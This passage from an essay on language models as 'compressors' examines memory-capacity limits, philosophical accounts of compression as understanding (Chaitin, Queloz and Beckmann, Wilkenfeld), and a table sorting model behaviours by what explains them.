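where $\pi_k$ is how often the task appears and $\lambda_{k,j}$ is how much the feature contributes to it. The best network with room for $N$ features keeps the $N$ with the highest values. Suppose a common task makes up 10% of the data, and one of its minor features has a contribution of 0.01. Its value is 0.001. The main feature of a rare task, with 0.25% of the data and a contribution of 0.3, has a value of only 0.00075. A network with room for one of them should keep the minor detail of the common task and fail at the rare one.

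Networks of different widths, trained on 32 such tasks, behaved as the ranking predicts, and training them up to ten times longer did not help. If the narrow networks had caught up, that would have counted against a memory explanation.

Still, no experiment can refute the theorem about random digits, though the claim that a particular model has reached its limit can be wrong. Wang, Xu and Guo's adapters gave many false answers while they apparently had plenty of unused capacity. An explanation based on memory therefore needs a separate measurement of capacity. Without one, every forgotten fact would count as proof of a shortage, and the explanation would explain no more than the label "compressor" does.

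The limit also does not describe how a network comes to drop a task. Huang and colleagues' wide networks kept the rare tasks because they had already mastered the common ones, which left updates for the common tasks too weak to overwrite the rare ones. This effect comes from gradient descent, and a different training method might waste less of the available space.

### Kepler and the stenographer

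The boldest answer to the charge that "compressor" only restates the training objective is that compression is understanding. Chaitin (2002) defends this thesis in *On the intelligibility of the universe*, arguing that a scientific theory is a program that calculates observations, and that understanding means explaining many facts with few assumptions.

Queloz and Beckmann test this idea on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the planets. Kepler reduced two decades of observations to three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by rewriting them in shorthand. Both compress the same data, but only Kepler's laws improve anyone's understanding of the planets.

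Chaitin could reply that Kepler's laws compress the records more than shorthand does, but that depends on what the records contain. Suppose each entry takes 1,000 bits, of which 960 are wording and 40 give a planet's position. Shorthand that halves the wording saves 480 bits per entry, while the laws can save at most 40. So we can't tell from the amount of compression alone which kind of regularity produced it.

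A person can also understand a process without being able to compress its output. Someone who knows that a coin is fair knows everything useful about its future tosses, yet can't shorten a record of past ones. The Bactra Review's *The Computational Beauty of Nature* makes the related objection that Chaitin accepts too few kinds of description for science. Manin (2013), in *Kolmogorov complexity as a hidden factor of scientific discourse*, divides theories of planetary motion into a highly compressed part, the laws, and a part that may be indefinitely complex. A description length includes the length of both parts, although most people would look for the understanding in the laws.

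The philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld (2019), in *Understanding as Compression*, keeps the identity between understanding and compression but adds conditions. On his account, one person understands a subject better than another to the extent that they can produce more useful information about it from a shorter, accurate description. Wilkenfeld recalls a fellow student who memorized a long logic proof for an exam and would have been lost after forgetting a single step, whereas a logician can rebuild the proof from a few remembered principles.

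Storing a proof by its repeated symbols would also save space, but Wilkenfeld doesn't want to call that understanding. Wilkenfeld replies that the account covers people, who would hardly ever find such a pattern useful, but grants that it is a fine way for a computer to encode a proof. This is reasonable for a theory of human understanding, but it leaves the case of language models open, since they may exploit patterns that no person could use.

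Queloz and Beckmann treat compression as a result and a sign of understanding, rather than as understanding itself. In their account, to understand a subject is to have an internal model of how its parts relate. Such a model makes the subject more predictable, and we don't have to store separately what we can predict. They call compression the "shadow" of that internal model.

The natural objection is that a zip program compresses text without understanding it. Queloz and Beckmann reply that the program does exploit some structure (repeated strings and frequent symbols), which is why Delétang and colleagues could get gzip to generate text at all. Compression is "promiscuous" in that very different structures can shorten the same data. We can tell which structure a compressor has found by looking at what else it predicts. For example, Kepler's laws and a shorthand for the notation could both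 shorten a book of planetary positions, but Kepler's laws also predict where Venus will be next month, while the shorthand helps only with other books in the same notation.

Shallow and deep knowledge do not divide neatly into knowledge of words and knowledge of the world. A grammar captures something much deeper about English than a table of which words follow which, though both are about language. A model could therefore understand text deeply while knowing little about planets.

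This makes the question testable by experiment. For example, researchers changed the location encoded inside the taxi-route model and so showed that it uses a street map. Measuring the length of the compressed routes could not have shown this. If every compressor grasps some structure, gzip understands something too, and the triviality charge applies again unless we specify the structure. Queloz and Beckmann accept that compression alone doesn't settle what a system understands. Their reply therefore supports explaining behaviour by the structure a model has learned, and treating compression as a reason to expect such structure.

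On their account, people's need to teach and to show others that they understand favours short principles. An AI system that only has to predict should instead become accurate but hard to interpret, which they call opaque understanding. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without a requirement to pass on what they know in a short message, then comparing how easy the models are to interpret.

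### Which behaviours need which explanation

The table sorts behaviours by what an explanation has to include. The last column gives a result that would have counted against each explanation.

| Behaviour | What the explanation needs | What would have counted against it |
|---|---|---|
| Models decode probable sentences better than improbable ones | The objective, given imperfect learning | Equal accuracy on both |
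| Base models invent birthdays for people missing from their training text | The objective | A well-calibrated base model that rarely did so |
| Storage of random data levels off | A memory limit | No relation between a model's size and the amount it stores |
| Newer models recall no more obscure facts than older ones of the same size | A memory limit, probably | A steady gain at fixed size |
| Small models fail at rare, complex tasks | A memory limit and interference during training | Small models catching up with more training |
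| Models learn "A is B" but not "B is A" | Training that never predicts A from B | Success on reversed questions after such training |
| Models miscount letters | Input in tokens | The same errors in models that read single letters |
| Models can use a fact in one question format but not another | Facts about training or architecture, mostly unknown | Transfer as soon as a model can handle the new format |
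| Different models compress their inputs differently | Differences in data and training, probably | The same pattern whatever the data and training |
| Models decline more often when wrong answers cost more | Instructions and post-training, outside the description | No change while the weights stay the same |
| The same model scores far higher with different software around it | Tools and memory outside the model, outside the description | Equal scores with both |
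| Reasoning models follow textbook logic where everyday reasoning differs | Post-training, probably, outside the description | The same pattern in their base models |

The last row comes from *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026). Reasoning models were nearly perfect when everyday reasoning agreed with formal logic, but matched everyday reasoning much less well when the two diverged. For example, people who hear "If you mow the lawn, I'll pay you" usually conclude that they won't get paid if they don't mow it, which doesn't follow in formal logic. Web text presumably contains far more everyday reasoning than textbook logic, so we would expect the opposite result from text prediction alone. Rewards for solving mathematics problems are a likely cause, but testing the base models would be needed to confirm it.

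The row on differences between models comes from Conklin and colleagues, who suggest data and training as the likely causes. All these models had the same basic objective, so the objective can't explain how they differ. Qin and Zhang point out that the correlation between compression and test scores covers only the bare model, so it doesn't help explain the row on software.

The row on reversed facts counts most against using "compressor" to predict behaviour, because an ideal compressor would have learned the reverse of each fact. The details of training that explain the model's failure to do so explain it equally well whether or not we call the model a compressor.
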